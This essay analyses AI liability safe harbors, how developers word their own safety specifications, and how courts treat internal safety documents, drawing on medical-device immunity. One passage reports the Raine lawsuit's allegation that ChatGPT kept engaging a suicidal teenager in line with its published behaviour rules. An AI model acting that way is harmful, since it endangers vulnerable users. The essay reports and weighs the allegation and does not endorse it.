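*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives an economic argument for complete safe harbors. Courts make mistakes, so even a safe company may lose a lawsuit, and this risk keeps some useful products off the market. The problem is serious when a product benefits society more than it benefits its maker. A regulator can reduce the risk by judging in advance which products are safe and requiring extra precautions for the others. For example, it can judge the safety of a nuclear plant by examining the design.

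In their model, full immunity for companies that comply is best if even a careless company's product does more good than harm. Otherwise, compliance should reduce the damages a company owes without eliminating them. They suggest that full immunity might suit some highly beneficial drugs, but not cars or airplanes.

Some AI products may meet the condition, such as a prescribing assistant that prevents far more overdoses than it causes. But immunity favors safe products only if the regulator can distinguish them from unsafe ones, even if imperfectly. If companies could classify their own products, those with unsafe products would also call them safe. A self-declared specification that nobody reviews comes close to letting companies do this.

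Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, also doubts that liability would suppress much valuable innovation. Weil argues that if AI is as beneficial as its supporters expect, developers will have strong reasons to invest even when they pay for the harm they cause. This argument is persuasive for profitable products, but less so for those whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them.

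### Vague wording and strategic first drafts

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains the usual trade-off between precise laws (rules) and open-ended ones (standards). Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them later. People are also more likely to follow a law when they can find out at low cost what it requires.

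A legislature has to weigh all these costs, but a developer that writes its own specification can leave others to bear many of them. To show that Larkfield had broken its promise of "appropriate measures", a patient's lawyer would first have to establish what those words required, and the difficulty of doing so is worth money to Larkfield. Vagueness also causes problems inside the company, since engineers need to know what to build, but Larkfield could give them precise instructions privately.

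A developer may also write its specification to influence a standard that someone else will set later. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that watches how much capital banks hold, hoping to learn how costly compliance is before deciding how much to require. A small bank cannot affect the decision, but a dominant one may hold less capital than it easily could to make a strict requirement look too expensive. If adjusting later would be very costly, the regulator may prefer not to insist. A rule fixed in advance prevents this but gives up the information that the banks' choices would have revealed.

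The RISE Act's requirement that model cards match those of "industry peers" could create a similar problem. Only a few large companies develop frontier models, so each would influence the benchmark that courts later applied to it. A large developer might hold back detail that it could easily publish, to avoid having to include it in every later card. However, a developer that could comply more cheaply than its rivals might publish a more detailed card to raise their costs.

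### Self-regulation under threat

If self-written standards tend to be lax, a credible threat of government action might make them stricter. Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty modeled this in 2005, and Van Koten and Ortmann tested it in a laboratory in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2014).

In the model, a client hires an agent to make an investment and cannot see how well the investment performed. The agent can report a poor result and keep the difference. An industry body can investigate and punish such fraud, but it wants to maximize its members' profits. If it investigates rarely, clients have to pay agents large success fees to keep them honest, so the members gain from weak policing.

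The government moves second and can add its own investigations, but these cost more, and clients pay for them. In Van Koten and Ortmann's main version, the industry body can investigate 0%, 32% or 67% of reports of poor results. Without a government, it would choose 32%, which earns its members 17 points, compared with 11 at 67%. With a government, choosing 32% prompts additional investigations that reduce the members' payoff to 10, while choosing 67% prompts none and leaves the payoff at 11. The industry body therefore chooses 67%.

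The participants' choices supported the model's predictions. But the threat does not always have this effect. Van Koten and Ortmann also calculated payoffs for investments that succeed half the time instead of a quarter of the time. In that case, fraud was more profitable and the industry body did better with a low investigation rate of 37%, even though the government added investigations of its own.

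An AI developer writing its own specification has more control than an industry body, which has to set one policy for many members. The threat of regulation might still push the developer to write a stronger specification if a regulator could replace a weak one with rules the developer would like less. New York's new office may have that power, because it can make rules. SB 3444 named no reviewer, and a federal law that preempted state rules without creating a regulator would remove much of the existing threat.

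### The best case for some protection

Liability can discourage companies from learning about their products. Ramakrishnan argues that a company has reason not to test for dangers because the results may frighten customers, and that lawsuits add to this reluctance. Careful testing can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but the records can also help a victim prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. Such knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct.

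This problem exists in many industries, but regulators often require manufacturers of other dangerous products to test them and disclose what they find. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially troubling for AI because so many of the experts work for the companies that build the models. If those companies avoid investigating whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, few outsiders can investigate instead.

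This could justify protection. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would let Larkfield prevent $10 million of expected liability, but the test records would add $15 million in expected punitive damages. Larkfield would lose $7 million by running the test. If the law prevented plaintiffs from using the records to seek punitive damages, Larkfield would gain $8 million. The law wouldn't need to excuse Larkfield from compensating patients, so this argument supports protecting honest investigation more than broad immunity. Even the narrower protection would also shield some companies that found a danger and ignored it.

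Ramakrishnan's options for legislatures include extra damages when a developer failed to look for or disclose the harm it caused, or failed to employ independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan does not recommend immunity and doubts that any change to liability would be enough, concluding that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and to let independent parties check the work.

Making liability stricter would not solve the problem either. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have even more to lose from evidence that it had caused harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights publicly. Misuse is harder to trace when people download the model than when the developer runs it and keeps logs, so the riskier release can bring less liability. A negligence rule at least lets a court ask whether the choice was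 reasonable.

### Customers, insurers and other pressures

The worked example may leave out reasons for Larkfield to write a strict specification. Those reasons would reverse its choice under the safe harbor only if they made a weak specification more than $31 million costlier than a strict one.

Customers could do this under the RISE Act, which would leave doctors liable when Larkfield was immune. A well-informed doctor would pay less for a riskier tool. If doctors deducted the whole expected cost of lawsuits from what they would pay, Larkfield would choose the strict text, just as if it had remained liable. But doctors may struggle to judge a tool's error rate before they buy it, and a vague specification doesn't help. Customers also have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Weil notes that people who have no dealings with an AI company cannot punish it by taking their business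 elsewhere. Most victims of the disasters that SB 3444 covers would probably have no such dealings.

Insurers would have conflicting incentives. Under the safe harbor, Larkfield's insurer would expect to pay $18 million in claims on the strict specification and $2 million on the vague one, so it would offer a lower premium for the vague one. The doctors' insurers would prefer the safer tool, and they might refuse to cover doctors who used a poorly documented one.

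Reputation might be a stronger deterrent. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies that found the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. But part of this pressure comes from the lawsuits, because lawyers who have to prove negligence look for evidence of how a company behaved. For example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Immunity that ended such cases early would leave the public with less information about what companies did.

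Self-regulation can weaken reputational pressure in another way. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that an industry body's investigations can displace the penalties that clients would otherwise impose by withdrawing their trust, and that clients can be worse off.

A company's safety staff have reason to prefer precise commitments, which are harder for a manager to ignore when a release is late. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, the company's lawyers can support the safety staff by arguing that good practice offers some protection from ruinous claims. When protection depends on the company's own wording, the lawyers can secure it more cheaply by changing the wording.

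The RISE Act and SB 3444 would withhold immunity from reckless developers. In the worked example, this exception has the same effect as the reviewer, so a developer would do better with the strict text if courts found recklessness in about a third of the cases against a developer with weak text. That rate seems high, because recklessness requires much more than ordinary carelessness. Recklessness also often involves disregarding a known risk, so the exception may deny immunity to a company that tested its model and ignored the results, but not to one that never tested it.

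### What theory cannot settle

These models identify which quantities matter but not how large they are. Nobody has measured how much liability an AI developer expects to avoid through a safe harbor, or how much it would lose by publishing a weak specification. Companies may not calculate these amounts carefully, and a founder who cares about safety may accept a higher cost. Evidence on medical device makers better shows how strongly companies respond to immunity in practice.

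Economic theory also cannot predict how courts will read the specifications. The worked example assumes a 2% chance of breach for vague wording because plaintiffs would struggle to prove that Larkfield had broken it. But a judge might read "appropriate measures" as what a careful company would have done, and let a jury decide whether Larkfield had done it. If that raised the chance of breach above 33%, the vague specification would cost more than the strict one, even with no reviewer.

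## How courts use a company's own safety documents

Without a safe harbor, a company that followed its own safety document still has to persuade a court that it behaved reasonably or that its product was safe. The effect of a new safe harbor on how companies write these documents would depend partly on how much strict and weak documents already help a company in court.

### What compliance earns

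The broadest evidence is the survey by Hurwitz and Lu, who searched Westlaw, a legal database, and found 107 injury cases in which a court discussed industry standards in a relevant way. They counted government rules, industry bodies' specifications, customary practice and companies' internal policies as standards. They concluded that complying with a standard almost never settles a case, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to make a company liable.

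The sample is too small for statistical analysis, as they acknowledge, and they don't report how many of the 107 cases went each way. They also disclose that ChatGPT looked for patterns in their case summaries and wrote the first draft of the survey's findings, which Hurwitz then revised. They prompted ChatGPT to look for false citations, but at least one error remains in a footnote that merges two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*.

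*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) states that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. This main finding is more reliable than the footnotes because it matches long-standing doctrine. Legislatures can decide otherwise, and some states have told courts to presume that a compliant product was safe.

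The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. The court held the owners liable even though few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The RISE Act would depart from this principle by judging a developer's model card on whether it is as rigorous as those of its "industry peers".

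A weak safety document therefore gives a company little protection in an ordinary lawsuit. Hurwitz and Lu imagine a company whose process for managing AI risks does not address how a companion app for young people should respond to signs of self-harm. The company could prove that it followed the process, and the jury could still find the process inadequate. Under Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, a developer could have gained immunity by following a protocol that committed it to very little.

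Complying with standards helps a company defend against punitive damages. In a 2015 forklift case that Hurwitz and Lu cite, a federal judge rejected a claim for punitive damages because the forklift met industry and federal standards. Others wrote those standards, though, and a court would probably give a company less credit for meeting a standard it wrote itself.

Some courts exclude evidence of compliance. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a manufacturer facing a strict-liability claim over a product's design can't show the jury that it met government or industry standards. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, and the court reasoned that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. A safe harbor would matter most in a state like this, because it would turn evidence the jury couldn't hear into a complete defense.

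### When a company breaks its own policy

Courts generally let an injured person show that a company broke its own safety policy, but they don't treat the policy as law. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime negligence case against an electric utility, the court treated the utility's internal standards as relevant to whether it had taken due care, but not as binding. It gave more weight to the utility's breach of a government permit, which helped to establish negligence directly.

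Violating its own safety policy hurts a company most in court when the violation made an accident more likely. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), in which a truck without a working backup alarm reversed into a police officer and killed him. The company's written policy required the alarm, and Massachusetts's highest court accepted the violation as evidence of negligence.

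Judges have worried for more than a century that using a company's internal rules as evidence against it punishes caution. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to let a jury consider a streetcar company's internal rules. The court reasoned that if such rules set the standard of care, a company would be worse off the more careful its rules were.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Indiana's Supreme Court held that jurors could hear about a company's manual but had to decide for themselves what ordinary care required. A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge had told jurors that they could treat the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may ask more of its employees than the law does.

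Suppose Larkfield runs only 200 of the 1,000 test cases it promised. Under the Minnesota approach, the promise would not hurt Larkfield in a negligence suit. Under the Indiana approach, the patient's lawyer could show jurors the promise and the test log. Larkfield could respond that 200 cases were enough, which would be a legally sound answer, though jurors might not like it.

A published policy does not usually create a new legal duty. Plaintiffs sometimes argue that a company voluntarily took on a duty by promising to follow a policy. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts typically want proof that someone relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the risk. In litigation over the seed company Syngenta's genetically modified corn, a federal court rejected such a claim from plaintiffs who had lost only money.

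Citing an outside standard can also count against a company. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), a company disputed whether certain workplace and industry standards applied to it, but its internal documents referred to them. A court could infer from those references that the company had considered the standards relevant. An AI developer that cites NIST's risk-management framework to make its document look rigorous may therefore make it easier for a plaintiff to judge the developer against that framework.

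Writing down as little as possible, as a cautious lawyer might recommend, also carries a risk. Hurwitz and Lu expect plaintiffs in AI cases to ask whether the developer had a defensible safety process at all. Because AI has few mature engineering standards, the company's own records may be the most concrete benchmark the court sees. A developer without records would have to rely on its employees' recollections.

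### When the text defines the defect

Product-liability law distinguishes between defects of design, manufacturing and warning. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a missing rivet in a ladder. The manufacturer is liable for the resulting injuries even if it inspected every ladder carefully. A design defect affects every ladder built to that design, and in many states the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

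Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that this distinction works badly for AI. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag's manufacturer intends it to respond to a set of physical triggers. If the airbag responds to them as specified and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

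The developer of an AI safeguard often intends the safe outcome itself, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash then departs from the developer's intention, even if the developer built the system carefully and the crash was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

Suppose Larkfield could describe the same safeguard in two ways:

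- **Outcome:** "The assistant prevents overdoses."
- **Mechanism:** "The assistant compares each prescription with the drug's maximum daily dose and displays a warning if the prescription exceeds it."

A doctor prescribes two medicines that both contain acetaminophen. One supplies 3 grams a day and the other 2 grams. Each is below the 4-gram maximum, so the assistant displays no warning, but the patient takes 5 grams a day and suffers liver damage.

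With the outcome wording, the overdose itself departs from what Larkfield intended, so the patient wouldn't need to prove that Larkfield was careless or could have designed the assistant better. With the mechanism wording, the assistant did what Larkfield intended. The patient could still claim that the design was defective because the assistant should have added up the acetaminophen in both medicines. She might well win, but she would probably need an expert to show that this alternative design was reasonable.

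Suppose that doctors using the assistant would otherwise prescribe 1,000 overdoses a year, and that the assistant stops 990 of them. If each of the other ten causes $1 million of harm, the outcome wording could cost Larkfield $10 million a year even if the company was not at fault. If Larkfield removed both the safeguard and the sentence, all 1,000 patients would be harmed, but none could claim that the assistant had departed from an intention to prevent overdoses. They would have to sue on another ground, such as defective design.

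Geistfeld proposes returning to what he regards as the original meaning of strict product liability, in the previous *Restatement*. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. If Larkfield had adequately warned doctors that the assistant missed about 1% of overdoses and checked each prescription separately, the missed acetaminophen overdose would not automatically count as a malfunction under either wording. If the assistant actually missed 20%, it would be more dangerous than doctors had reason to expect.

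This would give developers less reason to rewrite safety goals as narrow mechanisms. It would also make the warning more valuable to them, so a company might try to warn that its product "may miss any overdose". Courts would have to reject warnings this broad as inadequate, or developers would move their vague wording there.

The perfection tax is still mostly a prediction. Geistfeld's argument concerns the goals that developers build into their systems, and a court might not treat a sentence in a published specification as part of the design. Whether AI software is a "product" is also unsettled. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that software usually didn't count as one unless it was part of a physical product. But in May 2025, a federal court allowed key claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

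If Geistfeld is right, developers have a reason to avoid stating ambitious safety goals even without a safe harbor. So researchers who found narrow wording after a safe-harbor law took effect would have to check whether the same developers had used it before the law.

### Specific promises and vague praise

Deception law gives companies a clearer reason to be vague. A deception claim generally requires a false or misleading statement that a reasonable person might rely on. "We test every version on 1,000 cases" is false if the log records only 200, but "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is much harder to disprove. Courts usually dismiss statements of the second kind as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person would take as a factual promise.

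Courts have applied this distinction to formal company documents as well as advertisements. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after regulators found serious violations. The company's code of ethics had stressed the importance of following the law, but a federal appeals court held that these statements were too generic to support a securities fraud claim.

A specific claim carries more risk, especially if the company never checked it. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), which Hurwitz and Lu discuss, the court allowed expert testimony that a company had promoted its compliance with published technical standards without testing for it. An AI developer that claims to follow an outside testing standard could face similar evidence.

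Vague language can carry legal risk when an industry's vocabulary gives it a definite meaning. Tesla sold a driver-assistance system under the name "Full Self-Driving". In a class action over the system's marketing, the parties disputed whether Tesla had implied a level of automation that the engineering body SAE defines in its standards. A phrase such as "red-teamed before release" could also become testable if developers agreed on what red-teaming involves.

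Both types of statement appear in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed in June under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which resembles the language courts have called puffery. It also quotes OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent surpasses human performance on realistic data-science tasks, which an expert could test.

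To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. The study covered several companies' chatbots, so the figure is not specific to ChatGPT. Plaintiffs have also sued online platforms over broken promises.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The most detailed attempt to use an AI developer's specification against it is the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in October, they made successive versions of OpenAI's behavior rules, which the company has published since May 2024 as its "Model Spec", central to the case.

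| Date | Document | Text that the Raines emphasize |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Behavior guidelines | Refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | First Model Spec | Offer crisis resources, but do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Revised Model Spec | Self-harm is missing from the "disallowed content" list; the assistant should "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" |

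The Raines argue mainly that ChatGPT followed the Model Spec's instructions to acknowledge a user's feelings, offer reassurance and keep talking, and that these instructions were dangerous. If a jury agrees, OpenAI could not defend itself by proving that ChatGPT followed the spec, because that would be part of the case against it. The Raines also allege that the rules conflicted, since ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also "assume best intentions".

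The plaintiffs use OpenAI's revisions as evidence of motive. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The complaint also objects that the 2025 text merely told ChatGPT to "try" to prevent harm. A developer that softens a commitment to avoid breaking it may therefore give a later plaintiff evidence that it weakened its safeguards.

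The documents are more ambiguous than the Raines suggest. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, which does not clearly cover every conversation with a distressed user. Under the 2025 version, ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI could also have made the change for safety reasons, because a flat refusal might leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. Revising the published text also does not prove that the model's behavior changed at the same time.

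The Raines also cite other OpenAI documents. They allege that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week, although its policy for catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. They also cite test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. In those results, GPT-4o scored 73.5% in longer conversations. It had earlier scored 100% on a test of requests for self-harm instructions, but the Raines infer that this test used single questions.

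In response, developers could publish fewer test results, a problem that a protection for honest testing would address. They could also test long conversations before release.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also relied on its own terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and argued that Adam had misused the product.

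This resembles an intended-use defense, since OpenAI is relying on its own rule about what users may do. The defense may be weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and the Model Spec's detailed instructions for conversations about suicide suggest that OpenAI foresaw at least some such conversations.

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The order dealt with case management and did not decide whether the Model Spec made ChatGPT defective.

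In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death case against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more related suits in San Francisco.

The RISE Act would not have stopped the Raines from suing, because Adam used ChatGPT himself, and neither would SB 3444, because a single death is far below its threshold.

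### Why court decisions reveal little about drafting

Most viable injury claims settle before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and the rest can take years. Hurwitz and Lu note reports that the Character.AI case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could rule on the main legal questions. If companies with the most damaging documents settle fastest, published decisions will understate how much those documents cost companies.

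Courts hear injury cases only after someone has been hurt, so a strict policy that prevented accidents rarely comes before a judge. Court decisions therefore can't show how often strict policies work. They also don't usually record the promises that a company's lawyers deleted before publication. The Minnesota court in *Fonda* predicted that using internal rules as evidence would penalize careful companies, but it had no data on whether companies wrote weaker rules as a result.

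*Raine* could produce better evidence if it reaches discovery, the pretrial stage when plaintiffs can demand internal records. Those might include drafts of the Model Spec and employees' reasons for changing it. The chat transcripts could also show how closely ChatGPT followed the published text. OpenAI (2025) said that it had filed the transcripts under seal, but that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A settlement could still keep the drafts private.

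## Medical devices: legal immunity and the wording of intended use

American law protects some medical device manufacturers from lawsuits, and it lets every manufacturer declare what its product is for. A 2008 Supreme Court decision settled which manufacturers were protected, so researchers could compare what companies did before and after it. They counted products and lawsuits but did not study how companies worded the intended use. The evidence on wording comes from another part of device regulation, where a single phrase can determine whether the government reviews a product.

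### Two routes to market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. It exempts most Class I devices, the least risky, from review before sale. Most of the others reach the market by one of two routes.

The easier route is 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012), the two devices must have the same intended use. That is enough if they also work the same way, but if the technology differs, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is safe and effective and raises no different questions about safety. The manufacturer chooses the predicate, though FDA can reject the comparison.

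Most Class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, need premarket approval. The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, even if it resembles one already on the market. The application includes safety studies, manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. Between 1995 and 2020, manufacturers filed 86,856 applications for 510(k) clearance and only 888 original applications for premarket approval, according to *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024).

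After premarket approval, the manufacturer still needs FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, including a change to the label, although it can sometimes make a safety improvement before FDA decides. An AI developer in California can rewrite its safety framework without anyone's approval.

### Lohr and Riegel

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 prevent states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Manufacturers argued that a jury verdict is such a requirement. If a jury finds a pacemaker's design careless, the manufacturer has to change the design or keep paying damages.

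In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let patients sue over devices with 510(k) clearance. FDA had decided only that the device was equivalent to an older one. That decision created no federal safety requirement specific to the device, so a verdict against the manufacturer would not conflict with one.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled 8–1 for the manufacturer of a device with premarket approval. FDA had reviewed the safety of that particular device, so its approval did impose specific requirements. The ruling blocked most state claims over design, testing, manufacturing and labeling, whether the patient alleged negligence or strict liability.

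Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke an FDA rule, because their claim is then "parallel" to the federal requirement instead of adding to it. Suppose FDA approves a pacemaker with a battery seal two millimeters thick, and the factory makes the seal one millimeter thick. A patient's lawyer could argue that the suit only enforces what FDA required. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have disagreed about which manufacturing claims count as parallel. The immunity therefore works partly like a safe harbor for manufacturers that conform to a specification, except that a government agency has first approved the specification.

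Supporters of the shield argue that FDA's scientists weigh a device's benefits for all patients, while a jury sees one person the device injured. They expect competition to make companies keep improving their products. Opponents reply that FDA depends on information from the manufacturer, that the public has no chance to challenge an application, and that lawsuits have uncovered dangers the agency missed. A manufacturer could also discover a fault after approval and remain protected until FDA learned of it or acted. Members of Congress introduced three bills to reverse *Riegel* in the session after the decision, but none became law.

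### How manufacturers responded to the shield

Gentry and McMichael (2020) used *Riegel* as a natural experiment, comparing high-risk categories of device with low-risk ones. After the decision, approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones. Companies that valued immunity would behave this way, since it is worth most for products that are likely to injure people. The comparison helps to rule out causes that affected all devices equally, such as a recession, but not other changes that favored high-risk devices after 2008.

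The immunity was useful only if it reduced lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers tried to get around it, for example by alleging defects in manufacturing instead of design. To check whether it worked, Galasso and Luo compared devices that had premarket approval with the riskiest 510(k) devices, those with more than 1,200 reports of harm or malfunction. After 2008, lawsuits over the approved devices fell relative to lawsuits over the 510(k) devices.

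Together, these results suggest that immunity can lead companies to seek a demanding outside review, but they don't show that it would improve a document that nobody reviews. After *Riegel*, a manufacturer could gain immunity only by persuading FDA that its device was safe and effective. FDA resembles the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who made a strict specification the cheapest choice by refusing protection to weak ones. Illinois SB 3444 would not have required an AI developer to persuade any reviewer before releasing its model.

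Very few AI devices have the legal immunity that comes with premarket approval. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 AI devices that FDA authorized up to 2023, 531 of them radiology products. Of the 691, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo (a route for new types of device that have no predicate but don't need premarket approval), and three through premarket approval. All 691 were in the middle risk class, where 510(k) clearance is normally enough, so their makers may not have considered immunity and rejected it.

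The public evidence on these devices is thin. Study sample sizes were publicly available for only 323 of the 691, and participants' demographics for only 31. FDA had authorized 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025, and a review that counted them is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. If Congress attached immunity to 510(k) clearance, manufacturers would get it by passing a much less demanding review than the one in *Riegel*.

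### What lawsuits do to new products

Most of Galasso and Luo's study concerns the effects of lawsuits themselves. They followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 across 2,089 narrow product categories, such as pulmonary valves. For each company, category and year, they recorded whether the company applied to the FDA to sell a new device and whether it was facing mass litigation, in which one federal court handles many similar suits together. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, which involved 215,483 cases but only 28 categories.

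In categories where a company faced litigation at some point, it filed at least one application in 37% of the years without litigation. During litigation, its chance of filing fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Other companies that sold the same type of device cut back about half as much. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered from around the second year after it ended. The companies did not cut back in other categories or slow their patenting.

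The size of the drop is uncertain. The estimate halved when Galasso and Luo controlled for each company's yearly trends within very narrow groups of related devices, but two other tests, one using the *Riegel* decision, found larger declines.

One possible reason for the pause is that a plaintiff may present a redesign as proof that the old product was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a product during litigation. Applications recovered only after litigation ended, however long it had lasted, which suggests that companies were not simply taking the time to build something safer. AI developers face the same risk with their documents. The Raine family, for example, used OpenAI's revisions of its Model Spec against the company. A developer might therefore leave a poor specification in place until a lawsuit is over.

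The devices that companies introduced during litigation appear to have been safer than earlier ones, and those they introduced afterward safer still. Both groups had fewer reports of injury and death, and those reports made up a smaller share of the total. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so the numbers could be lower partly because fewer patients used the devices. Doctors may also have avoided using these kinds of devices on their sickest patients.

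Patents provide a crude measure that doesn't depend on usage, and the results are consistent with the other evidence. During litigation, companies filed a larger share of patents with words such as "safe" or "failure" in the title or abstract, and the share returned to normal afterward. If lawsuits do push companies toward safer products, immunity would weaken that push. Galasso and Luo did not test whether the devices that *Riegel* shielded became less safe.

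Their earlier work, from 2017, found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, relative to other states. This supports the idea that doctors' own liability would keep some pressure on AI developers under the RISE Act.

### Public and hidden reports of harm

Manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to FDA, which normally publishes the reports in a searchable database. From 1999 to 2019, FDA let the makers of some devices send quarterly summaries instead, because its staff could not keep up with the individual reports. It did not publish these summaries, and few people knew about the program until Kaiser Health News wrote about it in March 2019. The program eventually covered 5.8 million reports in 102 product categories.

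This accident let Galasso and Luo separate the effect of harm from the effect of publishing reports of it. More public reports made litigation more likely, but more hidden reports did not. Plaintiffs' lawyers search FDA's database for potential cases and could not find reports that FDA had not released.

The finding supports Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage AI developers from looking for faults and disclosing them. Device law already protects honest reporting in one narrow way, by generally barring plaintiffs from using a manufacturer's mandatory reports as evidence in court. But lawyers can still use the public reports to decide whom to sue. A law that merely kept an AI developer's test results out of court would probably remove only part of the legal risk of publishing them.

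Little evidence suggests that manufacturers used the program to conceal serious harm. Companies with more deaths and serious injuries filed fewer hidden reports, other things being equal, partly because FDA's rules excluded deaths and some serious injuries from the program. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies used the program mainly to save time.

### Michigan's immunity for drugs

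Michigan gave drug manufacturers a broader shield than *Riegel* gave device makers. From 1995 until February 2024, people in Michigan could not bring product-liability suits over a drug if four conditions held, according to Secrest Wardle's *Michigan Drug Immunity Repeal Gives Shot in the Arm to Plaintiffs’ Bar* (2023):

- FDA had approved the drug.
- The company had not obtained the approval by fraud.
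- The drug and its label complied with the approval.
- FDA had not withdrawn the approval.

By 2023, no other state gave drug manufacturers such a blanket defense.

*Evaluating Retroactivity Of Mich. Drugmaker Immunity Repeal* (Knutson and Sweet, 2024) reports that Michigan's drugmaker immunity law stopped thousands of plaintiffs from recovering money and discouraged countless others from suing. It is an account by lawyers and does not compare Michigan with other states. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* records testimony that the law had kept residents and the state's attorneys general out of many national drug cases.

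The repeal left drug makers with some protection. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Pharma Shield Law Furthers Debate on FDA Preemption* explains that Michigan law still presumes a manufacturer isn't liable if the relevant aspect of its product complied with federal or state regulations. Industry groups objected that courts would have to work out what a plaintiff must show to overcome the presumption.

Even a careful study of Michigan would probably reveal little about how immunity affects drafting. A drug has one FDA-approved label for the whole country, and Michigan has about 3% of the US population, so a company had little reason to reword a label for Michigan. An AI developer could much more easily reword its safety protocol to gain immunity in one state, because it doesn't need a regulator's approval.

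### How intended use determines the rules

A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, so the use a manufacturer declares limits which predicates it can choose. The declared use also determines what evidence FDA needs, because the agency judges an application for premarket approval under the conditions of use on the proposed label. A company with approval for a coronary artery stent can't market it for blocked bile ducts until FDA approves a supplement.

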